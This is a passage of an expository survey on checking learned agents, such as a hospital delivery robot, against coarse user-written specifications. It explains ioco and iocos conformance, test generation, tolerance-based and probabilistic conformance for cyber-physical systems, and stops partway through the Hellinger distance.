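# Checking learned agents against coarse specifications written by their users

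## Agents, traces and specifications, with one example

Conformance checking compares what a system does with a written statement of what it should do. Computer scientists developed its theory for systems such as communication protocols, where a designer can list every incoming and outgoing message. Learned agents are a newer case. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, and a learned agent gets its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. The person checking it is often its user, who can state a few coarse rules but cannot inspect its internal workings. Whether a mathematical definition of conformance can serve that user is an open question, and researchers in testing, control engineering, logic and AI planning answer it differently.

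### The hospital robot

Suppose a robot carries supplies to two hospital wards, A and B. A user can describe its dealings with the staff in six symbols. Three are inputs, which testers conventionally mark with a question mark: ?requestA and ?requestB, for a call from either ward, and ?pause. The other three are outputs, marked with an exclamation mark: !deliverA, !deliverB and !reportFailure. The user then writes two sentences:

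- After ?requestA, the robot must either deliver to ward A or report failure.
- After ?requestB, the robot must either deliver to ward B or report failure.

Those two sentences are the whole specification. The user doesn't mention ?pause or a second request that arrives while the robot is carrying something.

*What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) uses an example much like this one, in which a robot takes first-aid items from a hospital warehouse to the emergency and primary care departments, and medicine to the pharmacy. The researchers wrote down the robot's possible behaviour themselves as a map of states, each recording which unit the robot is in and what it is carrying. The robot with the six symbols has a policy instead of such a map. A policy is a function, often a neural network, that takes in the robot's observations, such as camera images and distances to the nearest wall,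 and returns the next action, such as a speed for each wheel.

Each run of the robot leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of its inputs and outputs. A trace can be short, such as "?requestA, !deliverA", or cover a full day's work.

### From two sentences to a conformance relation

To compare traces with the user's sentences, a tester needs the sentences in a form a computer can work with, usually a labelled transition system. *Time for Quiescence* (2025) defines this as a set of states, one of which is the start; a set of actions, divided into inputs and outputs; and a set of steps, each leading from one state to another under one action. The system's traces are the sequences of actions it can go through from the start.

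The hospital robot needs only three states: idle, A waiting and B waiting. The input ?requestA leads from idle to A waiting, and from there either !deliverA or !reportFailure leads back to idle. Ward B has three matching steps, which makes six in all. Drawing the sentences this way assumes that "must either deliver or report" refers to the robot's next output. The user may only have meant that one of the two should happen eventually, in which case a delivery to ward B in between would be allowed.

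| Trace | Under the transition system |
|---|---|
| ?requestA, !deliverA | allowed |
| ?requestB, !reportFailure | allowed |
| ?requestA, !deliverB | ruled out |
| ?requestA, ?requestB, !deliverB | undecided |
| ?requestA, ?pause, !deliverA | undecided |

The last two rows are undecided because no step leads out of A waiting under ?requestB or ?pause. A specification with such gaps is partial. This one also leaves a choice open in a part it does cover. After ?requestA, the robot may deliver or report failure, and the user has not said when it should do which. Partial specifications are normal in testing. Aerts, Reniers and Mousavi note in *Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a textbook chapter on testing machines that combine software with physical parts, that testers usually work with models that cover only some aspects of a system's behaviour.

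The comparison also needs a rule, called the conformance relation. Janssen and Tretmans write in *Matching Implementations to Specifications* that it expresses when an implementation is correct with respect to a specification. Aerts and colleagues describe it as a mathematical relation between two models, an abstract one (the specification) and a more concrete one (the implementation). It typically requires every output of the implementation to be one that the specification allows. When the specification is partial, testers restrict the relation to the behaviour that the specification covers.

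A mathematical relation cannot hold between a physical object, such as a robot in a corridor, and a diagram. Jan Tretmans, who did much of the founding work in this area, addresses this problem in *Testing Concurrent Systems* (1999). He assumes that every real system under test has a formal model that no experiment available to the tester could distinguish from the system, though nobody has to know what the model is. Every formal verdict about a real machine depends on this assumption, called the test hypothesis. Randomness alone does not invalidate it, because Tretmans lets one test consist of several runs and compares the whole set of observations.

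### From sensor values to symbols

The robot produces wheel speeds and drawer movements, not the symbol !deliverA, so somebody has to define which of these outputs count as a delivery to ward A. The abstraction function maps an agent's detailed states or actions to the user's symbols.

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, show how a trace works for a mobile robot in a small building with a kitchen, a lab, an office, a closet and a meeting room. They choose a handful of statements that are true or false at any moment, such as "the robot is in the lab" or "the robot is within wifi range". A labelling function assigns to each exact position of the robot the set of statements that are true there. The trace lists these sets in order as the robot drives, with a new entry only when the set changes. A continuous path across the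 floor plan becomes {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}, and so on, where "room" is the meeting room.

Tumova and colleagues point out that others make the record by reading the labels at fixed time intervals instead. The choice can change the verdict for the same path. One of their rules requires the robot to go to the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen, where "right after" means in the next entry of the record. The drive above satisfies this rule when the record has one entry per change. But if the record has one entry per second and the robot spends five seconds in the kitchen, the same drive breaks the rule, because the entry after the first "kitchen" is "kitchen" again.

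For the hospital robot, the abstraction function must determine whether !deliverA happens when the robot enters ward A, when its drawer opens, or when a nurse takes out the right parcel. The two sentences look equally clear under all three readings.

### Why a learned agent is harder to check

A vending machine is the classic small example in this field. It takes a coin and dispenses a drink, and its designer has a diagram of everything that happens in between. The hospital robot differs from the vending machine in several ways.

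Nobody wrote down what the robot does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the behaviour of machine-learned systems as "developed experimentally", with inner workings too opaque for the understanding that justified confidence needs. This matters less for defining conformance than for gathering evidence of it. Testers have long treated systems as black boxes, and Aerts and colleagues remark that even for conventional machines the specification models are often missing or out of date. But an engineer who doubts a test result for a vending machine can read its design, and a neural network has nothing comparable to read.

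The robot also works on continuous data, while the user's rules are about wards and parcels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, observe that safety requirements concern objects, spatial relations and events in time rather than pixels. Sensor readings have to be converted into symbols before anyone can apply a rule, and decisions have to be converted back into physical movement. Each conversion can lose information. Zheng and colleagues recommend conformance testing on an explicit symbolic picture of the agent's surroundings, which would give the rules something to refer to. Their paper is a research agenda, and they concede that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions still affect the symbols.

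Srivastava and Fainekos argue in *Safety Beyond Verification* that conventional verification relies on a designer who knows in advance what the product is for and can write down its safety properties. A robot that takes on whatever task its user has in mind has no such designer. Conventional methods can still establish limits that should hold for every task, such as a maximum speed. In their hospital example, however, these methods cannot establish whether the robot might take critical medication to the wrong room, because nobody knows at design time which room is the right one.

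Finally, the robot may change after delivery, because it keeps learning or because the manufacturer updates it. Srivastava and Fainekos add that the designer's expectations can fail even if the agent doesn't change, since an agent that plans computes new behaviour for each new task and building. Continued learning is a more direct problem for the test hypothesis, which assumes a single model behind all the tests. If the policy changes between Monday and Friday, the tests on those two days are of different policies.

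### Three questions that people run together

"Does the robot do what the user asked?" is at least three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

In engineering, validation means checking whether the written specification matches what the user wants. A robot that answers every request with !reportFailure satisfies both of the user's sentences but would be no use to a ward. A specification can also forbid behavior the user would accept. A robot that drops off a parcel at ward B on its way to ward A may suit everybody but still break the rule about the next output. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) predicts that people with no training in logic or robotics will increasingly give robots their tasks. It discusses the instruction to visit "the kitchen and the office" in order. An expert might translate this into a formula that makes the robot go to the kitchen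 and later to the office, and overlook that the robot could also visit the office before the kitchen. Ruling that out takes an additional constraint, and only the user can say whether it should be added.

A conformance relation addresses whether the agent conforms to the specification as written. Given the two models, this question has a definite answer, whatever the user had in mind. Aviation engineers carefully separate it from the question of what the user wants. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* explains a scheme that grew out of workshops sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The scheme has three properties. Intent holds when the recorded behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness holds when the implementation is correct with respect to the record. Innocuity holds when anything in the implementation that the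 record does not require has no unacceptable impact. Engineers can sometimes establish one property without the others. For a neural network that monitored a battery on board an aircraft, they established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. The scheme also assumes, with no justification required, that the people concerned know enough to express what they desire. That may be reasonable for an aircraft manufacturer, but it is a lot to assume of a nurse with six symbols.

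*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between what the designer wants, the proxy objective the system learns from, and what the system actually does. The user's two sentences are not that proxy objective, though the two are easy to confuse. The robot was probably in service before the user wrote them, and its training may have rewarded something else, such as short routes.

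An agent can pass a thousand tests and still not conform to its specification, and it can conform even when nobody has good grounds to believe that it does. Tretmans calls a set of tests sound if every conforming system passes it, so that a failed test always exposes a real fault. He calls it exhaustive if every non-conforming system fails at least one of its tests. Sound test suites can be built in practice, but exhaustive ones are usually infinite. The hospital robot, for example, can receive requests in sequences of any length, and a fault might appear only after the fortieth request.

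Bloomfield and Rushby calculate how little a clean record proves. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, and we know nothing else about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is about even. A failure rate of one in a billion hours, roughly what regulators expect for catastrophic failures of airliners, would take some 115,000 years of testing to support this way. An engineer who is also 95% confident that the system contains no faults can expect about 10n further hours without failure from the same n hours of testing. The gain comes from examining how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for machine-learned components. A delivery robot does not need to be as reliable as an airliner. But they warn that even to support a rate of one failure in a thousand demands, the tests must be a random sample of real working conditions, and the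 test oracle (the procedure that decides whether each result is a pass or a fail) must be right. The robot's oracle includes the abstraction function, with its threshold, drawer and nurse.

### Four views

Researchers have proposed four main ways to relate a learned agent to a user's specification. In the first, the agent conforms if, after every trace the specification covers, it produces only outputs the specification permits. This is the idea behind Tretmans's relation ioco (input-output conformance). The second is a looser match for engineers who work with continuous signals and chance. An output may come slightly early or late, differ slightly in value, or agree with the specification only with a certain probability. In the third, the user writes rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, and a program checks each run against them. One such rule is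 "whenever a request comes, a response follows". *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents the fourth, in which a separate program queries the agent and describes what it can do in the user's own vocabulary, so that the user can judge.

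## The view that an agent conforms if it produces only permitted outputs

Tretmans formalized the first of the four views in the 1990s as the relation ioco. *Logical characterisations, rule formats and compositionality for input-output conformance simulation* (Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues, 2024) describes ioco as the de facto standard for testing systems with inputs and outputs against a model.

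### Inputs, outputs and silence

Ioco separates inputs from outputs by who controls them. Tretmans writes in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence* that a system can never refuse an input and its environment can never block an output. In one of his examples, the first press of a candy machine's only button produces liquorice. Later presses do nothing, but the machine still accepts them, because taking an input without reacting counts as accepting it. Testers call a system input-enabled if it accepts every input in every state. Ioco requires this of the implementation but not of the specification, so the user's diagram can leave out ?pause even though the robot must accept that input whenever somebody presses the button.

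A state is quiescent if the system can neither produce an output nor take an internal step from it. Testers write δ for quiescence and count it as an output. Janssen and Tretmans note that, in practice, a tester detects δ by waiting for a timeout. δ is necessary because ioco works by forbidding outputs. Without δ, a robot that ignored every request would conform, because it would never make a forbidden delivery.

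The suspension traces of a specification are the traces it has once every quiescent state has a loop labelled δ. In the hospital robot's diagram, only the idle state is quiescent, since the two waiting states have outputs. So "δ, ?requestA, !deliverA, δ, δ, ?requestB" is a suspension trace, but "?requestA, δ" is not.

The definition also needs two operators:

- **s after σ** is the set of states that s may be in once the trace σ has happened. It can contain several states, because a diagram may have two steps with the same label leading to different places.
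- **out(Q)**, for a set of states Q, is the set of outputs, including δ, that are possible in at least one state of Q.

For an implementation i and a specification s, the relation is then:

**i ioco s if and only if, for every suspension trace σ of s, out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).**

The traces come from the specification, which is how ioco handles partial specifications. "?requestA, ?pause" is not a trace of the user's diagram, so the definition does not directly restrict what the robot does next. What this freedom amounts to is disputed, and a later section discusses it. *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019) informally introduces ioco as requiring every observable trace of the implementation to also be a trace of the specification, which would be a stricter relation. A robot that accepts ?pause has traces that the user's diagram lacks, but it can still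 conform under the definition.

### The hospital robot under ioco

With three states, the sets are short. Writing ε for the empty trace:

- out(s after ε) = {δ}
- out(s after ?requestA) = {!deliverA, !reportFailure}
- out(s after ?requestA, !deliverA) = {δ}

The sets for ward B have the same form. Here are four robots and what each can do after ?requestA:

| Robot | out(i after ?requestA) | Verdict |
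|---|---|---|
| Takes everything to ward B | {!deliverB} | fails |
| Does nothing | {δ} | fails |
| Nearly always delivers to A, very occasionally to B | {!deliverA, !deliverB} | fails |
| Reports failure after every request | {!reportFailure} | conforms |

The third robot fails however rare the mistake is, because out collects what is possible and ignores how likely it is.

The fourth robot conforms because the relation requires only that its outputs be a subset of those permitted. Where a diagram permits several outputs, the implementer may pick one and never produce the others. *Compositional Testing with IOCO*, by van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans, explains the intuition that whoever writes such a choice does not know or care which output the system produces, as long as it produces at least one. That is reasonable for a protocol designer who wants to leave room for different products,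 but the nurse who wrote "deliver or report failure" cared a great deal. She meant that the robot should deliver if it can, and the diagram cannot express that condition. If she deleted !reportFailure, the robot would be at fault whenever a locked door stopped it from delivering. She could add an input such as ?blocked and permit a failure report only after it, but then somebody has to decide when ?blocked has occurred.

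The diagram also imposes a rule that the user never wrote. Idle has no outputs, so it permits only silence, and a robot that brings ward A an unrequested parcel doesn't conform. Under ioco, an input missing from a state leaves the robot's reaction open, but an output missing from a state is forbidden there. If the user tries to allow the delivery by drawing a loop labelled !deliverA at idle, then idle is no longer quiescent, δ drops out of the permitted set, and a robot that waits quietly for its next request now fails. To permit both, she needs two versions of the idle state, one with the extra delivery and one without, joined by an internal step, which few ward staff would work out by themselves.

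### Generating tests from the diagram

A program can derive tests from the specification alone. Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, describe the most cited method as a repeated free choice among three moves: stop, apply a randomly chosen input, or check for outputs. Throughout the test, the program keeps track of the set of states that the specification may be in. One run on the hospital robot could go like this:

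1. The set is {idle}. The program chooses to send an input and picks ?requestA. The set becomes {A waiting}.
2. No input leads out of A waiting, so the program can only stop or observe. It observes. If the robot produces !deliverB or δ, the verdict is fail. If it produces !deliverA or !reportFailure, the set returns to {idle} and the test goes on. Suppose the robot delivers to A.
3. The program observes again. Only δ is permitted, so a second, unrequested delivery would be a failure. The robot stays silent until the time limit.
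4. The program sends ?requestB, and the set becomes {B waiting}. The robot answers !reportFailure, which takes the set back to {idle}.
5. The program stops with the verdict pass.

The program never sends ?pause, because no state in the diagram accepts it. If the robot drops its parcel whenever somebody pauses it, no test from this specification will detect this.

Tests made this way are sound (no conforming system fails one), because step 2 gives the verdict fail only when a trace of the specification has led to an output outside the permitted set, which ioco rules out. The set of all tests the program could generate is also exhaustive (every non-conforming system fails at least one), because any violation consists of a finite trace followed by one forbidden output, and some sequence of random choices sends the inputs in that trace and then observes the output.

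No finite part of that collection is enough to check the robot, because it could correctly serve as many requests as the longest test contains and then take the next parcel to the wrong ward. Even if the length of the tests is limited, their number grows exponentially with that limit. Each request can come from either ward, so there are 2ⁿ sequences of n requests, about a trillion for n = 40, and a fault could appear in only one of them.

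Testing takes more work when a robot can act differently on each run of the same test. The robot fails a test if any possible run ends in the verdict "fail", so one run without a failure does not rule out a failure in the next. Simao and Petrenko object that the method is complete only "in some theoretical sense". The tester has to repeat each test an unknown number of times and has no way to know when to stop.

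### What makes a finite suite possible

Their alternative draws on an older tradition, the testing of finite state machines. The tester fixes a fault domain, the set of machines, correct and faulty, that the system under test might be. A finite test suite then only has to expose the faulty machines in that set.

The main theorem of *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* limits the domain of implementations by their number of input states, the states in which a system accepts inputs. If the specification has k input states, a finite test suite can be both sound and exhaustive for all implementations that have at most k and meet some further conditions. The tests bring the system to each state, apply each input there, and then use a sequence of inputs and observations to distinguish the resulting state from the others. An implementation that passes has at least k input states,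 because the tests have distinguished that many, and by assumption it has no more than k. Every state of the implementation therefore has a counterpart in the specification, so there is no extra state that could contain an undetected fault.

For the hospital robot the theorem gives a surprisingly small suite. Leave out ?pause, because the method assumes that an input state accepts every input. Idle is then the only input state, so k = 1, and three tests are enough:

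- Wait, and check that the robot stays silent.
- Send ?requestA, check that the answer is !deliverA or !reportFailure, and check for silence afterwards.
- Do the same with ?requestB.

The guarantee covers only robots that return to the same condition after every job. A robot that remembers only which ward each of its last ten requests came from can be in 1,024 conditions when the next request arrives, so the theorem does not apply to it. Although some neural policies have no memory and react only to the current camera image, the tester is checking the whole robot, whose state includes its position, battery charge and remaining load. A small bound seems hard to justify for such a machine, and a bound in the millions would be useless even if correct.

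Both systems must also be deterministic, meaning that an action leads from a given state to only one next state, although a state may allow several outputs. Neither may produce outputs forever without a new input. The implementation must also be "input-eager", meaning that it reads any waiting input before producing an output. Simao and Petrenko need this last condition because real testers and systems can act at the same moment. For example, a nurse in ward B may press her button just as the robot hands over a parcel in ward A. The tester may then record either "?requestA, !deliverA, ?requestB", which the diagram covers, or "?requestA, ?requestB, !deliverA", which it doesn't.

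### Conforming parts can make a non-conforming whole

A robot usually has several components, and under ioco it may not conform even if each of them does, so testing the components separately is not enough. Van der Bijl and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine with two components. A money component takes coins and orders a drink from a drink component, tea for 50 cents and coffee for one euro. The drink component's specification allows it to answer an order with either the drink or an error signal. The money component's specification has no step for receiving an error. Its builders made it return one euro when it receives an error, which ioco permits because the specification leaves that input open. The machine as a whole does not conform, even though each component conforms to its own specification.

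The specifications also have to be joined, and this can make a correctly built machine fail. A joined diagram keeps a signal between the parts only where both diagrams have a step for it, so the error disappears from the joined specification. After a one-euro coin and an order for coffee, that specification permits only coffee, but the real machine may produce coffee or an error, so it fails.

The hospital robot could run into the same problem. Suppose a dispatch program turns button presses on the wards into requests, and its specification leaves out what happens when the robot reports failure. The joined specification then contains no failure reports, so a robot that reports failure, as its own specification permits, makes the whole system non-conforming.

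Hiding the internal signals causes a second problem. In another of their examples, the specification leaves open how the system reacts to an input a after it has output x, and the implementation then outputs y. Once x is hidden, an outside observer can't distinguish "x, then a" from a alone. The specification requires silence after a alone, so the permitted y now counts as a fault.

Both problems disappear if the specification accepts every input in every state. Van der Bijl and colleagues prove that joining components and hiding their signals then preserves conformance. For users who don't want to write complete specifications, they propose "demonic completion", which sends every unlisted input to an added state of chaos where the system may do anything. The resulting relation is slightly weaker than ioco, so some systems that failed before now conform. A tester can check this weaker relation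 using the original diagrams by skipping every trace that contains an unlisted input, which avoids many pointless tests. But the guarantee for the joined system covers only conformance to the completed specifications. In the dispatch example, the joined specification would permit anything after a failure report.

Their result is also useful for testing learned agents, because a tester can often test a policy only through the robot that the policy controls. If the specification is complete and the rest of the robot has no faults, any failure of the whole robot is due to a real fault in the policy. A faulty policy can still pass, because the rest of the robot can mask the fault.

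### Traces and choices

Ioco depends only on which outputs can follow a trace, not on how the system came to have those options. Suppose a user draws a different diagram for ward A, in which the robot moves into one of two states on ?requestA. In the first it is on its way, and only !deliverA can follow. In the second it has given up, and only !reportFailure can follow. The robot is supposed to choose between them when the request comes in. A robot that postpones the choice until it reaches the ward still conforms under ioco, because after ?requestA it can produce !deliverA or !reportFailure, and so can the specification if both of its states are taken together.

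Gregorio-Rodríguez, Llana and Martínez-Torres proposed a finer relation, iocos, in *Input-Output Conformance Simulation (iocos) for Model Based Testing*. It pairs states of the implementation with states of the specification. As Aceto and colleagues define it, a pair (p, q) is acceptable under three conditions:

1. p accepts every input that q accepts.
2. For every input that q accepts, each step that p can take under it has a matching step from q, and the two steps lead to another acceptable pair.
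3. Each output step of p has a matching output step from q, again leading to an acceptable pair.

The implementation conforms if its start state forms an acceptable pair with the start state of the specification. The undecided robot does not conform, because its state after ?requestA would have to pair with "on its way" or "given up", and each of those specification states lacks one of the robot's two possible outputs there.

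Every system that conforms under iocos also conforms under ioco. Aceto and colleagues refute an earlier claim that the two relations coincide for input-enabled implementations, using a counterexample with the same structure as the undecided robot. They also prove that the relations coincide when the implementation is input-enabled and the specification is deterministic. The user's original six-step diagram is deterministic, so she can ignore the difference. The difference matters only when a diagram has two steps with the same label leaving one state.

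The finer relation, iocos, is of limited use to someone who can only watch the robot. A robot that makes a choice immediately and one that delays it can produce exactly the same traces, so a tester who records only traces cannot tell them apart. Testing for iocos requires more, such as returning the robot to the same internal state and seeing what else it might do from there. A simulator that saves and restores states can do this, but it is close to impossible in a hospital corridor.

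Iocos is also transitive, which is a more practical advantage when people work out a specification in stages. If the robot conforms to a detailed diagram and that diagram conforms to a coarse one, the robot conforms to the coarse one. Ioco cannot compare two partial diagrams, because it requires an input-enabled system on the left-hand side. Janssen and Tretmans repair this by defining one specification as a refinement of another if every implementation that conforms to the first also conforms to the second. A program can decide whether one finite diagram refines another, although the size of its calculation may grow doubly exponentially with the number of states.

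Janssen and Tretmans also discuss a diagram to which no implementation conforms. Its only input is a button, and its first response should come after two presses. The response must be x if the tester waits for silence only before the first press, and y if the tester waits only between the presses. Observing silence does not change the state of the system, so any response it gives when the tester waits both times must also be possible in the other two cases. That response would have to be both x and y, which is impossible. A deterministic diagram like the nurse's always has a conforming implementation, since a robot that follows it and ignores all unlisted inputs conforms.

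### The case for using ioco on learned agents

This view suits a neural policy because its definition refers only to traces. A neural network, a hand-written planner and a human porter with a radio could all take the same test, and the tester needs no access to weights, training data or source code. Tretmans, who was not writing about learned robots, listed four situations in which testing is useful: the system is too complex to model reliably, it includes physical parts that cannot be modelled formally, somebody else owns its model, or a model exists and needs to be checked against the real system. A delivery robot with a proprietary neural policy fits the first three. He points out that a proof gives certainty about a model of the system, so verification is only as good as that model.

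Ioco also requires little work from the user. She can write a partial specification with a few symbols, and a failed test gives her a readable trace, such as "?requestA, !deliverB". If the manufacturer replaces the network, she can keep the specification and run the tests again. Janssen and Tretmans name several tools based on the theory, including TorX, TGV and TorXakis. However, the worked examples in these papers are candy and coffee machines. The theorems hold for any system that satisfies their assumptions, but whether a learned agent does so needs closer examination.

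The most important assumption, called the test hypothesis, is that the robot behaves like some fixed formal model, even if nobody knows which one. For ioco, as van der Bijl and colleagues state it, the model must be an input-enabled labelled transition system.

Even for a policy that never changes, the hypothesis provides weaker support than it seems to. A model with six symbols has to treat everything the symbols leave out as arbitrary variation. Suppose that morning sun on a door sign sometimes sends the robot to the wrong ward. In the model, both !deliverA and !deliverB are then possible after ?requestA, so the robot is correctly judged not to conform. But a tester who works only at night will never reach that verdict, however many runs she does, and nothing in the specification indicates that she should also test in the morning.

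The ioco theory excludes systems that can take internal steps forever. A robot that circles the corridor without ever delivering is such a system if its movements are not among the symbols, so strictly speaking ioco does not apply to it. A tester who set a time limit would record silence (δ) and fail the robot, which seems right. But if her limit were ten minutes, she would also fail a robot that needs eleven for a delivery, and the two sentences give her no way to choose the limit.

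Finally, ioco takes the symbols as given, whether or not anyone can relate them to what a neural policy does. It also treats each output as either permitted or not, so it gives the same verdict whether a parcel arrives one second after the time limit or never arrives, and whether a robot picks the wrong ward once in a million requests or every time.

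## The view that conformance needs tolerances and probabilities

Ioco fails a robot for a single output outside the permitted set. Control engineers consider this the wrong demand on a physical machine, because sensor noise, play in the gears and communication delays change its output slightly on every run. Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati (2025) point out in *Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems* that a tester who makes no allowance for this variation will fail machines that are working within their expected limits. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed defining conformance as a measurable closeness between the outputs of two systems, typically a model and the machine built from it.

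### Agreement up to a small shift in time and value

Suppose a model of the hospital robot predicts that its speed jumps from 0 to 0.5 m/s at 2.0 seconds, but the real robot jumps at 2.1 seconds. For a tenth of a second the two speeds differ by 0.5 m/s. A tester who compares them moment by moment and allows a difference of up to 0.05 m/s will fail the robot, even though nobody on the ward would notice the delay.

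The definition that Abbas and colleagues introduced lets the tester look slightly earlier or later for a match. Two signals y₁ and y₂ are **(τ, ε)-close** if both of these hold:

1. For every time t, there is a time s with |t − s| ≤ τ and ‖y₁(t) − y₂(s)‖ ≤ ε.
2. For every time t, there is a time s with |t − s| ≤ τ and ‖y₂(t) − y₁(s)‖ ≤ ε.

Two systems are (τ, ε)-conformant if they produce close outputs for every input.

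With τ = 0.2 s and ε = 0.05 m/s, the signals agree. At 2.05 seconds the model is moving at 0.5 m/s and the robot is standing still, but 0.05 seconds later the robot reaches that speed too. In the other direction, the robot's speed of 0 at 2.05 seconds matches the model's speed at 1.95 seconds. Every other moment also has a match. The signals would still agree with τ = 0.1 s, but not with a smaller τ. Without the second condition, a robot that did everything in the model and also lurched forward once would pass.

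A program tests for this kind of conformance by searching for a starting condition and an input for which the two outputs are not close. Abbas and colleagues also use the fact that loosening a tolerance can never turn a pass into a fail, so the program can search for the tightest tolerances at which the two systems still agree. This gives an engineer more information than a pass or fail result.

*Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khakpour and Mousavi, 2015) compares this definition with two others and finds several limitations. The definition does not support partial models, so the reference must have an output for every input. It also treats a system as a function with one output signal per input, so it cannot express a choice like "deliver or report failure". Tolerances also add up across comparisons. If the robot stays within 0.1 s and 0.05 m/s of a simulator,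 and the simulator stays equally close to the designer's model, the robot may differ from the model by 0.2 s and 0.1 m/s.

Another relation they examined, hybrid input-output conformance, extends ioco to continuous movement. It keeps ioco's rule for outputs and adds that where the specification describes movements under the same inputs, the robot's movement must be one of them. This relation allows specifications to leave inputs out, but it has no tolerances, so it would again count the late start as a fault.

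### Closeness can ignore the order of events

(τ, ε)-closeness matches each moment separately, to a past or future moment in the other signal, and the matches can be out of order. Suppose the model robot steers around a bed by drifting left at 0.5 m/s for one second and then right at 0.5 m/s for one second, while the real robot drifts right first and then left. With τ = 1 s, every moment of drift in one velocity signal has an exact match one second away in the other. The signals are therefore close even with ε = 0, although the robots pass the bed on opposite sides and are a metre apart at the widest point.

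A tester who compared positions instead of speeds would have caught this, since the real robot is never left of its starting line. But other signals have the same problem. If τ is one minute, closeness cannot distinguish a robot that spends a minute at ward A and then a minute at ward B from one that visits them in the opposite order for the same times.

The Skorokhod metric, named after the mathematician Anatoliy Skorokhod, solves the problem by putting all the matches on one timetable. The tester may stretch or squeeze the time axis of one signal but never reverse it. Formally, r ranges over the continuous, strictly increasing maps of the time axis onto itself, and

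**d(y₁, y₂) = inf over r of max( sup |r(t) − t| , sup ‖y₁(t) − y₂(r(t))‖ ).**

The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest difference that remains after the shift. For the late start, a timetable that moves 2.0 seconds to 2.1 seconds leaves no difference, so the distance is 0.1. For the bed, a timetable that lines up the two leftward drifts has already gone past the real robot's rightward drift, so the model's rightward drift has nothing to match. Every timetable leaves a difference of at least 0.5 m/s, and the robot fails. The metric combines seconds and metres per second in one number, so an engineer has to decide how to weight each.

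### Bounding the distance with high probability

Comparing one signal with one signal is not enough for a robot that behaves differently each time it receives the same request. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, give both systems the same input, measure the distance d between their outputs, and require that it is rarely large:

**P(d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.**

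Y₁ and Y₂ are the random output signals, and δ is the failure probability the engineer accepts. The distance d can be the largest gap between the signals at any moment, the gap summed over the whole run, or the Skorokhod distance.

To estimate the bound, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on the next one. It works like this:

1. Run both systems on 99 randomly drawn inputs and record the 99 distances.
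2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
3. For δ = 0.05, calculate p = ⌈(99 + 1)(1 − 0.05)⌉ = 95, and take the 95th smallest distance as the bound.

The distance for one more input drawn from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so with a probability of at least 95% it is no larger than the bound. If the bound is at most ε, the systems conform. The argument requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution or the inner workings of either system, which makes it suitable for neural networks. A smaller δ requires more runs. The minimum is 19 pairs of runs when δ is 0.05 and 999,999 when δ is one in a million, because with fewer there is no p-th distance to take.

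The bound applies only to runs from the same source, so 99 runs at night give no bound for the morning. For inputs with an unknown distribution, Qin and colleagues use a stricter definition that takes the worst input in a given range. For two controllers of a simulated car, they divided the possible starting positions into 25 cells and collected 650 runs in each. The bound at the 90% level rose from about 0.67 to 0.82.

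### Carrying a result from one system to another

Engineers want conformance mainly so that they can reuse an analysis. Suppose they have shown that the model robot stays at least 0.3 m from every wall, and that the real robot always stays within ε = 0.1 m of the model's position. The real robot then stays at least 0.2 m from every wall, because it can be at most 0.1 m closer to a wall than the model is. Qin and colleagues prove the general version, including the probabilities. If the model keeps its clearance in 95% of runs and the real robot stays within ε of the model in 95% of runs, both conditions hold in at least 90% of runs, and in those the real robot stays at least 0.2 m from every wall.

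A tolerance in time makes this harder. With (τ, ε)-closeness, the robot is within 0.1 m of a place where the model was up to τ seconds earlier or later. Walls don't move, so the 0.2 m clearance from them still holds. But a nurse walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.3 m in 0.2 seconds, which is the model's whole clearance, so the model's clearance and the closeness bound together do not guarantee any distance from moving people.

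The transferred guarantee can also be correct but too weak to use. In the simulated-car example, the first controller kept a safety margin of at least 0.30 in 95% of runs, while the two controllers' paths differed by up to 0.71. The second controller was therefore guaranteed only a margin of at least −0.41, and a negative margin means the rule is broken. When Qin and colleagues tested the second controller directly, its margin was at least 0.11 in 95% of runs.

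They also compared two learned lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule allowed a deviation of 2.25 from the centre of the lane, and the bound on the distance between the controllers was 1.88. To show that the second controller obeyed the rule, the first would therefore have had to stay within 0.37 of the centre. Even a flawless controller could not have done this, because the runs started up to 1.0 from the centre. Two learned policies can both do a task well and still take quite different paths, and this seems to be usual.

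*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) defines two systems as conforming if they satisfy each rule in a chosen family with nearly the same probability. One such family is "reach the target within t seconds", for every value of t. This definition doesn't require comparing the systems' paths. Wang and colleagues found that neural lane-keeping controllers conformed to a conventional one if the networks were large enough, while a small network might not. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can satisfy a rule equally often and still behave completely differently. This objection is fair if an engineer wants to reuse other results about the system, but a nurse who cares only about where the parcels end up would probably prefer Wang's definition.

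### Comparing distributions, and the vehicle-platoon experiment

Araujo and colleagues compare neither single paths nor success rates. At each moment, they estimate the distribution of each system's output over many runs and measure how far apart the two distributions are. For densities f and g they define the Hellinger distance as

**d(f, g) = ½ ∫ (√f(t) − √g(t))² dt,**

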